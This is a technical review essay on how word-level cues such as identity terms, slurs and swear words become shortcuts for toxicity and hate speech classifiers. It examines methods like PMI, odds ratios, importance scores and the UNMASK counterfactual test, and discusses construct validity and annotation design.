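Counting every word in a dataset removes the need to guess which words are cues. But Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that these counts cannot show whether a model uses a cue. Researchers therefore have to search the data without a fixed list to find unknown cues, then run an experiment on the trained model to check whether it uses them.

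### Mutual information and odds ratios

Most searches start from a two-by-two table for each word. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comments, and "muppet" appears in 40 of the 200 toxic ones and eight of the 800 harmless ones:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "muppet" | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Does not | 160 | 792 | 952 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The word's productivity is 40/48, or 0.83. Pointwise mutual information, which Wiegand and colleagues used to find "football" and "commentator", also allows for how common the label is:

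PMI = log₂ [ 0.040 / (0.048 × 0.2) ] = log₂ 4.17 = 2.06 bits

"Muppet" and the toxic label occur together about four times as often as they would if they were unrelated. The odds ratio divides the odds that a comment with the word is toxic by the odds for a comment without it:

odds ratio = (40 / 8) / (160 / 792) = 24.75

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Unlike PMI, it does not depend on the share of toxic comments in the dataset. If a researcher keeps only a quarter of the harmless comments, including two of the eight with "muppet", the odds ratio stays at 24.75 but PMI falls to 0.93.

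Both measures overrate rare words. A misspelling that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, has a PMI of 2.32 bits, more than "muppet", and an infinite odds ratio. *Competency Problems* (2021) notes that a strict ranking by PMI would return words that occur only once. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) corrects for this by adding 100 to every count. "Muppet" would then have 140 toxic and 108 harmless comments (56% toxic) and the misspelling 101 and 100 (50%), so "muppet" would rank higher. *Competency Problems* instead uses a statistical test that accounts for both a word's frequency and its link with the label. A word unrelated to toxicity that occurs once still has a 20% chance of appearing in a toxic comment here, so one occurrence is very weak evidence.

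### Importance scores from a trained model

Occlusion means hiding a word from a trained model and recording how much its score changes, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did with single words in the Davidson data. The result for one sentence depends heavily on the other words in it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore averaged over many contexts. They had a language model replace the words around a term, and calculated

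φ(w) = average over sampled contexts of [ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

where s is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate".

In a BERT model trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, the 20 words with the highest average importance included names of groups, such as "jews", "mexican" and "muslim". The top 20 also included "nihon" and "nitrous", a word hardly anyone would list as a suspected cue. These two probably ranked high because BERT splits rare words into pieces and they begin like the n-word.

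To measure false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing 25 group identifiers. They assumed that these articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. BERT flagged 22% of them. They then retrained it with a penalty for giving the identifiers any importance of their own:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the group identifiers w in the post

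For comparison, they also deleted the identifiers from all training and test posts. The figures are averages of ten training runs, in per cent:

| Method | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | News articles not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identifiers deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
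| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The strong penalty prevented as many false alarms as deletion, with recall nine points higher. It reduces the model's reliance on the identifiers across contexts without deleting them, so the model can still use them to tell who is under attack. After retraining, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the importance ranking, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose by about 300. The gains were smaller for the classifier trained on Stormfront posts, but it had initially flagged only 8% of its news articles.

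The correction still needs a list of identifiers, and Kennedy and colleagues chose their 25 from the words with the largest weights in a bag-of-words classifier. They could therefore find a cue only if it was a single word and somebody recognised it as suspicious.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues searched more widely. For each tweet that a BERT classifier got wrong, they found the training tweets that had most influenced the answer, then the words that made those tweets influential. Leaving aside words from a hate speech lexicon, they found "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" in the Davidson data. Replacing "white" with a mask token changed the classifier's answer in 33.3% of the tweets containing it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The figure was 13.6% for "you" and 7.6% for "!". They regarded all these tokens as artefacts. That seems right for the punctuation, but "white" and "trash"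 together form an insult, so some of the changed answers may reflect a real change in meaning.

More recent work supports the use of importance scores, within limits. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of score with the effect of swapping identity terms. The best scores reliably picked out the predictions that a swap would change most. Occlusion worked best for BERT, and gradient-based scores worked best for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model. Penalising reliance on identity terms during training reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy. But the scores were poor at identifying the fairest of several models, and swapping terms in a validation set did better. Qwen3-4B was also poor at spotting its own biased predictions. It labelled only 86 of 4,000 as biased, and swaps affected those 86 less than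 the rest.

### How UNMASK finds candidate cues

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines an open-ended search with an experiment on the model. The paper applies this method to CivilComments, a collection of human-labelled online comments introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, and to BERT and RoBERTa, two older classifiers trained on that collection.

The search starts with 5,000 comments, balanced between toxic and harmless. GPT-4o reads them in small batches without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a rule, a line of code that is true or false for any text. One rule for film reviews is true if the review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". A rule can also count words or measure length, which a list of single words cannot do. The search cannot find patterns that no such rule can express, such as a writer's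 style.

A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o fixes the code if it doesn't. The program then merges patterns that have similar descriptions and match nearly the same comments.

| Stage | Patterns left for CivilComments |
|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 1,695 |
| Duplicate descriptions merged | 506 |
| Code checked and repaired | 418 |
| Overlapping patterns merged | 223 |
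| Selected after statistical tests | 10 |

The statistical tests use 70% of the comments for discovery and 30% for replication. For each pattern and label, the program builds a two-by-two table and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of so strong an association arising by chance. With 223 patterns and two labels there are 446 tests, so a 5% threshold would let through about 22 even if no pattern had anything to do with toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that satisfies

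p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

It accepts that result and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to 5%. A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the comments held back for replication.

The program then removes patterns that predict the label poorly. It also removes any pattern found in more than 90% of the texts with a label, on the assumption that the pattern is probably part of the label's definition. Frequency is a crude test of this, because a pattern can be part of the definition and still be less common. Insults are part of what "toxic" means, for example, but no list of insults appears in 90% of toxic comments, so the filter doesn't remove them. Finally, the program ranks the remaining patterns by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and keeps the top ten.

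### Checking that the model uses a cue

A first check uses existing comments in which the cue and the label disagree. If a cue is associated with toxicity, the program tests whether the classifier calls harmless comments toxic more often when they contain the cue. All ten CivilComments cues passed this check for both classifiers. The check isn't conclusive, because harmless comments with the cue may differ from those without it in other ways too.

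The main experiment therefore edits the comments. GPT-4o rewrites a comment to remove the cue while preserving the label, so a toxic comment has to stay toxic. The cue's own code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label independently. If the rewrite fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The program then calculates the change in the classifier's probability for the label that the cue predicts:

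Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava call a cue exploited if it meets three conditions:

- the average probability falls by more than three percentage points
- the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test
- the change is in the expected direction.

The last condition adds nothing to the first, since a fall of more than three points is already in the expected direction.

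Their results on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, show why the experiment is useful. One cue for "contradicts", with an odds ratio of 5.39, is a premise with a word such as "there" or "is" and a hypothesis with "no" or "none". On the same 78 rewritten pairs, BERT's probability for "contradicts" fell significantly, while RoBERTa's hardly changed. Only BERT appears to have relied on the cue, even though the association in the data was identical for both models.

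A failed test is harder to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava did not confirm that either model uses the MNLI cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, and they take this as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee use. But the models may well use this cue too. Its average fall was 7.4 points, nearly the same as the 7.9 points for negation in the hypothesis, which they confirmed with 421 pairs. They had only 27 pairs for the unconfirmed cue.

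### Ten cues in CivilComments

These are the changes in BERT's probability for "toxic" when GPT-4o removed each cue, in percentage points:

| Cue | Contains identity terms | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | No | −66.8 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | Yes | −52.1 |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | Yes | −49.5 |
| Sexual orientation terms | Yes | −49.4 |
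| Racial or ethnic identifiers | Yes | −48.5 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | No | −48.3 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | Yes | −46.3 |
| Religious keywords | Yes | −43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | No | −39.7 |
| Interjections | No | −24.3 |

RoBERTa's figures were within about four points of these. All ten cues met the conditions for both classifiers. Six contain identity terms, which together cover six of the eight groups that the benchmark version of the dataset tracks. The search missed the terms for the other two groups, men and women. The ten cues overlap, since four of them include both "black" and "white".

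The sizes of the changes are also misleading, because when a comment contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together. If removing both "stupid" and "Muslims" from a comment lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.35, the test credits each cue with the full 60 points, even if removing "Muslims" alone would have lowered it by five. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the figures are upper limits for the individual cues. In a stricter test, they removed one cue and kept the others, and nine of the ten cues, all except interjections, still passed on BERT.

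For comparison, they ranked single words by PMI. The top ten were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight identity groups. PMI favours words that appear almost only in toxic comments, and identity terms also appear in many harmless ones. Researchers who looked only at the top of the list would conclude that the dataset's cues were insults and miss the identity terms.

### Worst-group accuracy before and after reweighting

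Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of whether a CivilComments classifier performs poorly on comments about particular groups. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) defines it as the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping subsets, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. A comment that mentions both Christians and Muslims counts in two of them. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that popularised the measure, reported that an ordinarily trained classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy but had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Giving more weight to a minority group in training raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

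*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) takes a good score as a sign that a model does not treat identity as an indicator of toxicity. A bad score is less informative because it can come from opposite errors. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the group with the lowest accuracy (44.0%) was harmless comments mentioning Black people, so the errors were false alarms. For Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT, it was toxic comments mentioning Christians, so the errors were failures to detect abuse.

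They tried to correct BERT by retraining only its final layer, which turns its internal representation of a comment into a label. For each cue, they drew equal numbers of comments from four groups: toxic with the cue, toxic without it, harmless with it and harmless without it. Among the comments drawn for a cue, that cue no longer predicts the label. Other researchers had done the same with identity groups that people had labelled by hand, but here the code for each cue defined the groups.

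| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Top ten words by PMI, after the statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Nine confirmed cues | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by nearly 13 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%, so the automatic cues were an adequate substitute. The strict test contributed little to the gain, since using all ten cues gave 70.7%, a difference of about one point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs.

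The gain does not show that BERT stopped relying on identity terms. The words chosen by PMI are insults that name none of the eight groups, yet balancing the data on them raised the score by nine points. Half of the comments in each balanced sample are toxic, a much larger share than in the full dataset, which probably makes BERT more likely to flag any comment. That alone would raise the score when the worst group consists of toxic comments that BERT had missed. Retraining on a sample balanced only by label would separate this effect from any drop in reliance on identity terms.

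A different correction led to a clearer trade-off. It trains a simple auxiliary model to predict the label from the cues alone, then trains the main model mostly on what the auxiliary model cannot predict. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's cues and 69.3% with PMI's top ten words. Ravuru and Srivastava also compared UNMASK's cues with the average of three simpler ways of choosing cues, for each of the 16 groups. For all eight identities, UNMASK's cues gave accuracy that was 0.1 to 6.1 points higher on harmless comments and 0.9 to 5.9 points lower on toxic comments.

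BERT had become less likely to flag comments that mention these groups, so it made fewer false alarms and missed more abuse. Ramponi and Tonelli's masking probably involved a similar trade-off. UNMASK and PMI differed by only about half a point on average across all 16 groups. PMI had better worst-group accuracy because the weakest group happened to consist of toxic comments, and that measure would not have shown the improvement on harmless ones.

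### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their method on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where they expected it to confirm nothing. The search found ten cues in each dataset, each a list of words such as "superb" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about five. Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues occurred often enough to test. None met the conditions, and probability fell by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

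Their explanation is that sentiment words correlate with the label because those words express what the task measures, whereas a cue such as negation in MNLI is logically separate from the label. They also write that models have "learned to ignore" these correlations. Neither statement explains the result well. If "superb" expresses what the classifier has to detect, a good classifier should use it. Derogatory terms express toxicity at least as directly as "superb" expresses approval, yet they had the largest effect of any CivilComments cue.

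Other evidence, including Pham and colleagues' test of single words in SST-2 reviews, suggests that classifiers do use sentiment words. In Ravuru and Srivastava's own experiments, erasing the directions linked to the eight IMDB cues from BERT's internal representation cut its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. They describe this erasure as a much coarser intervention than removing words, so it may have destroyed other information too, but the drop would be hard to explain if the model ignored those words.

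A more likely explanation is that the rewrites kept the evidence and changed only its wording. GPT-4o had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so a "terrible" film might become one that "fails in every respect". IMDB reviews are also long, averaging 231 words, and usually express the same opinion several times. The model would then be able to make the same prediction without the listed words, even though it may have used them when they were present.

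Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that deleting the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews, such as "8/10", clearly understates how much BERT uses them. In 100 reviews with ratings, deleting the rating changed BERT's answer in 9% of cases, but subtracting it from ten changed the answer in 34%. After the rating is deleted, the rest of the review still supports the original answer. Reversing the rating makes it conflict with the rest of the review, which shows how much weight BERT gives it. UNMASK only removes cues, and its ten IMDB cues do not include ratings, so BERT may still take shortcuts on these reviews even though UNMASK confirmed no cues.

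### Removing the insult from a toxic comment

A rewriter can make a bad review polite without making it less negative. It is harder to make a toxic comment polite and keep it toxic, because the rudeness may be the only thing that makes it toxic. "This bloody plan will never work" becomes harmless without the swear word. "Only an idiot would let people like her vote" can become "People like her should not be allowed to vote", which is still abusive. "You're an idiot" can become "You are not very bright", which is milder but still insulting.

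Research on detoxification, the rewriting of toxic texts as harmless ones, relies on the first kind of example. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) restricts toxicity to vulgar or profane language and excludes texts with deep insults or hatred. Under that definition, removing the rude words is supposed to change the label. In *MultiParaDetox* (2024), crowd workers check that a rewrite has the same meaning and is no longer offensive, the opposite of what UNMASK requires. But *LLM in the Loop* (2025) notes that some toxic texts cannot be made harmless without losing their meaning. In these texts the message itself is toxic, and UNMASK can use them most easily.

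Derogatory wording can therefore be removed from only some toxic comments without changing the label. If GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B work as intended, the experiment covers only comments that remain toxic without the insult, so its result may not hold for simple name-calling. If they sometimes accept a rewrite that is no longer toxic, part of the fall in BERT's probability is a correct response to harmless text.

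Ravuru and Srivastava had a graduate-level reviewer check 100 accepted rewrites, and 94 had kept their label (45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments, the toxicity dataset). However, the reviewer saw only five rewrites per cue. Even if all five for derogatory terms kept their label, the true failure rate for that cue could plausibly be as high as 45%. The audit also treated toxicity as a yes-or-no question. A rewritten comment can still be toxic but much milder than the original, so a classifier that becomes less certain about it is not necessarily making a mistake.

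## Whether a dataset measures abuse or vocabulary

Tests of word cues can show that a model relies on a word, but whether that is a mistake depends on what the label means. Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a dataset or test measures what its makers say it measures. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, so researchers infer it from something they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend the idea of construct validity to computer scientists. In one of their examples, American health programmes used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less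 access to care, and only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black.

Offensive-language research uses annotators' labels as a proxy for abuse. If the annotators labelled posts by their vocabulary, a classifier can predict those labels almost perfectly and still be poor at detecting hate speech.

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into several aspects. Content validity means a measure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. A hate speech dataset with hardly any implicit abuse has weak content validity. Discriminant validity means a measure does not track other constructs more closely than it should. Labels that follow dialect or swearing have a problem with discriminant validity. Convergent validity means a measure agrees with other sound measures of the same construct.

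### Swear words, slurs and identity terms

If a label means only that a text contains bad language, a swear word is not an artefact. Even then, a word list may be a poor substitute for the annotators. *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) explains that AbuseEval's experts marked abuse as explicit if it contained profanity or a slur and as implicit otherwise. They marked 798 of the 2,927 abusive posts as implicit and the other 2,129 as explicit. The lists that Yin and Zubiaga used match only 764 of the 2,927, so at least 1,365 of the explicit posts contain no listed word. The experts therefore either recognised many insults that the lists lack or looked at more than vocabulary.

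Slurs are imperfect evidence of hate speech, since people also quote and reclaim them. A reader needs identity terms to judge whether a hostile sentence attacks a protected group, but the terms alone are not evidence of hate.

### Is every predictive word an artefact?

*Competency Problems* rejects these distinctions for any task meant to test whether a machine understands language. In such a task, the paper argues, "all simple feature correlations are spurious". Its criterion is that each label should be equally likely given any single word:

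P(label | word) = 1 / number of labels

The paper's example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is more common in favourable reviews, but a competent reader knows that it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences and would not judge a review by that word alone. A machine that judges reviews this way has learned how often the word appears in favourable and unfavourable reviews, not how a sentence expresses an opinion. According to the paper, using this correlation does make sense if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately.

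It also gives a simple model of how the correlations arise. Suppose that a slur occurs equally often in hateful and harmless posts, and that a collector discards each harmless post containing it with probability r. Among the remaining posts with the slur, the share that are hateful is

P(hateful | slur) = 1 / (2 − r)

If a collector starts with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts and discards half of the harmless ones, two thirds of the remaining posts are hateful. If the collector discards 90% of the harmless ones, the share is 91%. Collecting more posts in the same way does not change this share, but it makes a slight bias easier to detect. A share of 55% is one standard error above an even split in a sample of 100 posts, and ten standard errors above it in a sample of 10,000.

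Under this model, an even split is the natural state and any departure from it is bias. That is reasonable for "football" but less so for a slur, which people use mainly as an insult outside datasets too.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that two properties need separating. A word is informative if it predicts the label in the data. The label is invariant to a word if changing the word, and nothing else, would never change the correct label. Eisenstein illustrates the difference with restaurant reviews made of a food, a verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". The food and the opinion occur together with these probabilities:

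P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α) / 4

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α) / 4

If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" helps predict sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change the opinion it expresses. The correlation is an artefact, and a model that relies on it will fail where reviewers prefer sushi.

"Delicious" is different, because replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the opinion. But the word would still predict nothing if reviewers negated exactly half of their adjectives, whatever their opinion, because "wasn't delicious" would then be as common as "was delicious". The criterion in *Competency Problems* requires this kind of perfect balance for every word, which real language almost never has.

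Eisenstein concludes that spurious words must be informative, but that many informative words are not spurious. Deciding which words are spurious requires knowledge of the task. The invariance criterion is also limited. It treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, since changing either word reverses the opinion, even though only "delicious" describes the food.

### One slur in three posts

These invented posts contain the same slur for a religious group:

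- Attack: "A family of [slur]s has moved in upstairs."
- Quotation: "He called me a [slur] and nobody on the bus said a word."
- Reclaimed use: "Happy birthday from one old [slur] to another."

The table shows the correct labels under two definitions, one for hate speech and one for any text that contains an offensive word. It gives the labels before and after replacing the slur with the group's ordinary name.

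| Post | Hate speech | Hate speech after the swap | Offensive wording | Offensive wording after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Quotation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reclaimed use | No | No | Yes | No |

Under the definition based on wording, the slur alone determines each post's label, so a classifier that flags all three posts is right. *Competency Problems* would not count this task as a test of understanding.

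Under the hate speech definition, the same classifier is wrong about two posts out of three. By the criterion in *Competency Problems*, whether the slur is spurious depends on what share of the posts containing it are attacks. It is spurious if the share is 90% but not if it is half. By Eisenstein's criterion, the slur is not spurious in either case, because the attack would not be hateful without it, so the classifier's mistake is ignoring the rest of the post.

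The two criteria suit different purposes. A test set with as many quotations and reclaimed uses of slurs as attacks is good for testing whether a classifier uses the rest of the post, since a keyword rule would score no better than chance on it. Ordinary posts lack this balance, but that is no reason to remove slurs from the training data. Invariance is the better guide to which words can be removed safely, and "football" and "RT" are good candidates.

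Whether replacing an identity term should change the label depends on the replacement. "I hate women" remains hate speech if "men" replaces "women", but not if "oranges" does. The label should depend on whether a sentence names a protected group, but not on which one. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction between features that have no bearing on the label and features that the label partly depends on. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks, and that methods that train a model to ignore every suspicious feature therefore wrongly assume that all such features are irrelevant to the label.

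### What annotators have to decide

Whether an annotator should react to a slur depends on the question being asked. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that hate and offence are separate concepts and that confusing them can invalidate findings on hate speech.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two styles of annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and disagreement counts as information. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one written rule, so disagreement suggests that someone misapplied the rule or that it is unclear. Neither style is better in general, but a platform enforcing a policy needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets follow neither style consistently, and so record neither a range of opinions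 nor a single standard.

An experiment tested the difference on 200 tweets from the Davidson data. Sixty annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, each labelled all 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
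| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

If annotators are asked for their personal feeling, one who answers yes because they dislike a word is correct, whatever the writer meant. If they are asked to apply criteria that exclude quotations, answering yes to a post that only quotes the word is an error. Annotators who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal view, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. This casts doubt on labels from crowd workers who had only a brief definition, as the Founta workers had at first, because they may not have applied the definition published with the dataset.

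High agreement does not prove that annotators considered more than the words. Twenty people who flagged every slur would agree perfectly, but Jacobs and Wallach would call their labels reliable, meaning repeatable, and not valid. Röttger and colleagues did not report whether their detailed guidelines changed how annotators treated slurs.

Reclaimed slurs show why neither style is enough by itself. An outsider who applies a written rule may not recognise a friendly use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, therefore asked annotators to draw on their "lived experiences" when deciding whether software should detect a post as hate speech. It also gave them definitions that distinguish using a slur with pride, using it to show camaraderie within the group, defending someone in a reply, and discussing the word itself. Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that accepting every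 annotator's view as valid gives equal standing to all positions on racism or sexism. The two styles are compatible if group members help establish how a writer used the slur and a fixed rule then determines whether that use counts as hate speech.

### Scores on other datasets

If two datasets measure the same construct, a classifier trained on one should do reasonably well on the other. Researchers therefore often use performance on other datasets as outside evidence of validity. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) cites an earlier comparison of four datasets in which macro-averaged F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. A large fall shows that the rule the classifier learned does not reproduce the other dataset's labels, but not that the rule is a list of words.

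A small fall in score can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend but counts arrests as crimes. It would probably agree with any other score that does the same. Likewise, the fairly good transfer between the Davidson and Founta datasets is little evidence that they measure abuse, because both are full of listed words.

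Differences in definitions are the main confounder. *K-HATERS* (2023) describes a Korean dataset and tests classifiers trained on 8,367 texts from each of three others. The classifier trained on KoLD, whose labels closely match those of K-HATERS, reached an accuracy of 0.629, 0.04 away from that of a classifier trained on K-HATERS itself. The BEEP! classifier often labelled merely offensive texts as hate, while the K-MHaS classifier often labelled them normal. These opposite errors would be expected if the datasets define "offensive" differently. Most of the errors that Wang and Song's four language models shared on HateCheck had a similar cause.

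The share of harmless texts also matters. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) uses English, French and Arabic test sets in which 11.8%, 20.4% and 27.3% of the texts, respectively, are harmless. It identifies this share as the decisive factor in how well a classifier transfers between the languages. A program that flagged every text as offensive would have an F1 of 0.94 for the offensive class on the English texts and 0.84 on the Arabic ones.

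### Thirteen datasets in one

Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025), in *[MASK]ED*, write that models trained on a single domain can perform up to 28% worse on others. They cite Niaouri, Machado Carneiro and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning is heading to the SUD (Socially Unacceptable Discourse) analysis*. But that study deliberately did not train on one dataset and test on another, so the 28% is weak evidence about how models perform outside their training domain.

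The study instead combined 13 English datasets into a collection of 470,768 texts with 12 different labels. It compared models trained on the whole collection with models trained only on the dataset they were tested on. These are some of the macro-averaged F1 scores for ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, and Llama 2, a general-purpose language model from 2023:

| Test data | ELECTRA, own dataset | ELECTRA, all 13 | Llama 2, own dataset | Llama 2, all 13 |
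|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Founta | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OLID | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Stormfront | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| TRAC | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Training on all the datasets combined raised ELECTRA's scores on eight of 13 datasets but lowered Llama 2's on 11. Llama 2's largest drop was 31 points, on OLID, even though its training data included OLID.

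ELECTRA's results are weak evidence about word cues, because the labels in the collection overlap. The same rude post might be "abusive" in Founta, "aggressive" in TRAC and "toxic" in a third dataset. Only Founta uses "abusive" and only TRAC uses "aggressive", so a model can choose the right label by recognising which dataset a post came from. Platform slang and recurring topics would help it do that, and may account for some of ELECTRA's gains. ELECTRA scored 0.80 on "abusive" but only 0.66 on "hate", a label that combines posts from ten datasets with different definitions. When the task was only to separate unacceptable posts from the rest, its overall score rose from 0.54 to 0.89.

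### Training on open hate and testing on implicit hate

Changing the style of the abuse within one dataset keeps the definition more stable. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, did this with four datasets. They trained classifiers on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate, then did the reverse. These are BERT's results on two of the datasets:

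| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Explicit | Implicit | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| AbuseEval | Implicit | Explicit | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| IsHate | Explicit | Implicit | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| IsHate | Implicit | Explicit | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute both patterns to surface wording. This explanation is doubtful for the models trained on explicit hate. A classifier that relied on slurs would miss implicit hate, but BERT missed almost none. On AbuseEval, about six in seven of its flags were wrong, which suggests that it flagged nearly everything.

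Differing definitions also affect the comparison. Zhao and colleagues count 32.9% of AbuseEval's posts as hate, which matches the share that are offensive or abusive, but the experts labelled only about 21% abusive. Llama Prompt Guard 2, one of the systems compared, had a recall of at most 0.03, but Meta built it to detect attempts to manipulate language models, not hate speech.

In a controlled experiment, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 reword 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets without slurs or open insults, while keeping the target and the hateful intention. After human checks, 375 remained. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive posts, had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.56 on the reworded tweets after training on explicit hate alone. CADET, their proposed method, reached 0.76. It is designed to represent a writer's intention separately from the style, and it trains the classifier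 to make the same prediction when the style changes.

The result supports the view that ordinary classifiers depend on open hostility, but the size of the effect is uncertain without scores for the same tweets in their original wording. The checks also removed nearly two thirds of the tweets, and the remaining ones may be unusually easy to reword. CADET's training applies Eisenstein's invariance to style, which is appropriate if the label means hateful intention but would teach the classifier to make mistakes if the label is defined by offensive wording.

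### Removing cues and removing exceptions

However, removing word cues may discard real evidence and let abuse through. Suppose 0.3% of posts on a platform are hateful, but 50% of those containing a certain slur are. A moderator with time to read only a few posts would find far more hate speech by starting with those that contain the slur. Some posts also consist of little more than a slur and a username, so a classifier that had learned to give the slur no weight would have almost no other evidence to use.

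The corrections for identity terms had this drawback to some extent. Masking usually lowered F1, and the correction based on UNMASK's cues made BERT miss more toxic comments.

Still, a 50% chance of hate speech can be enough to send a post to a human reviewer but not enough to delete it automatically. If software deleted every post with that slur, half of the deleted posts would be quotations, objections or friendly remarks, many of them written by members of the group the policy protects.

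Adding harmless posts that contain the slur, as Dixon and colleagues did with identity terms, is a safer remedy because the classifier can still use the word as evidence.

Some methods of cleaning data tie labels more closely to individual words. One procedure in *[MASK]ED* finds the highest-scoring word in a text and gives the text the label under which that word occurs most often. With one version of the word scores, this raised F1 on the HatEval dataset from 77.0 to 87.1 but lowered it on a set of election tweets from 72.5 to 52.7. Niaouri and colleagues present the method as a way to correct wrong labels, and they recommend human checks.

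But when a text quotes a slur and is correctly labelled as not hateful, its label disagrees with its strongest word. If the test texts were also relabelled, a higher score was almost guaranteed, because the labels then matched the word cues more closely. If only the training texts were relabelled, the higher score suggests that HatEval's test labels already followed the word cues. In either case, the relabelling would not make the dataset a better measure of hate speech.

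### What a dataset's authors would need to report

A dataset that claims to measure hate speech first needs a written definition of it, and Wang and colleagues found none for 23 of the 135 datasets they surveyed. The definition should say how to label borderline cases. For instance, Parent and colleagues state that replies pointing out discrimination are not abusive and that swearing for emphasis is not abusive in itself. They also count political parties and professions as identity groups, which HateCheck does not, so a classifier trained on their labels is likely to fail some of HateCheck's tests.

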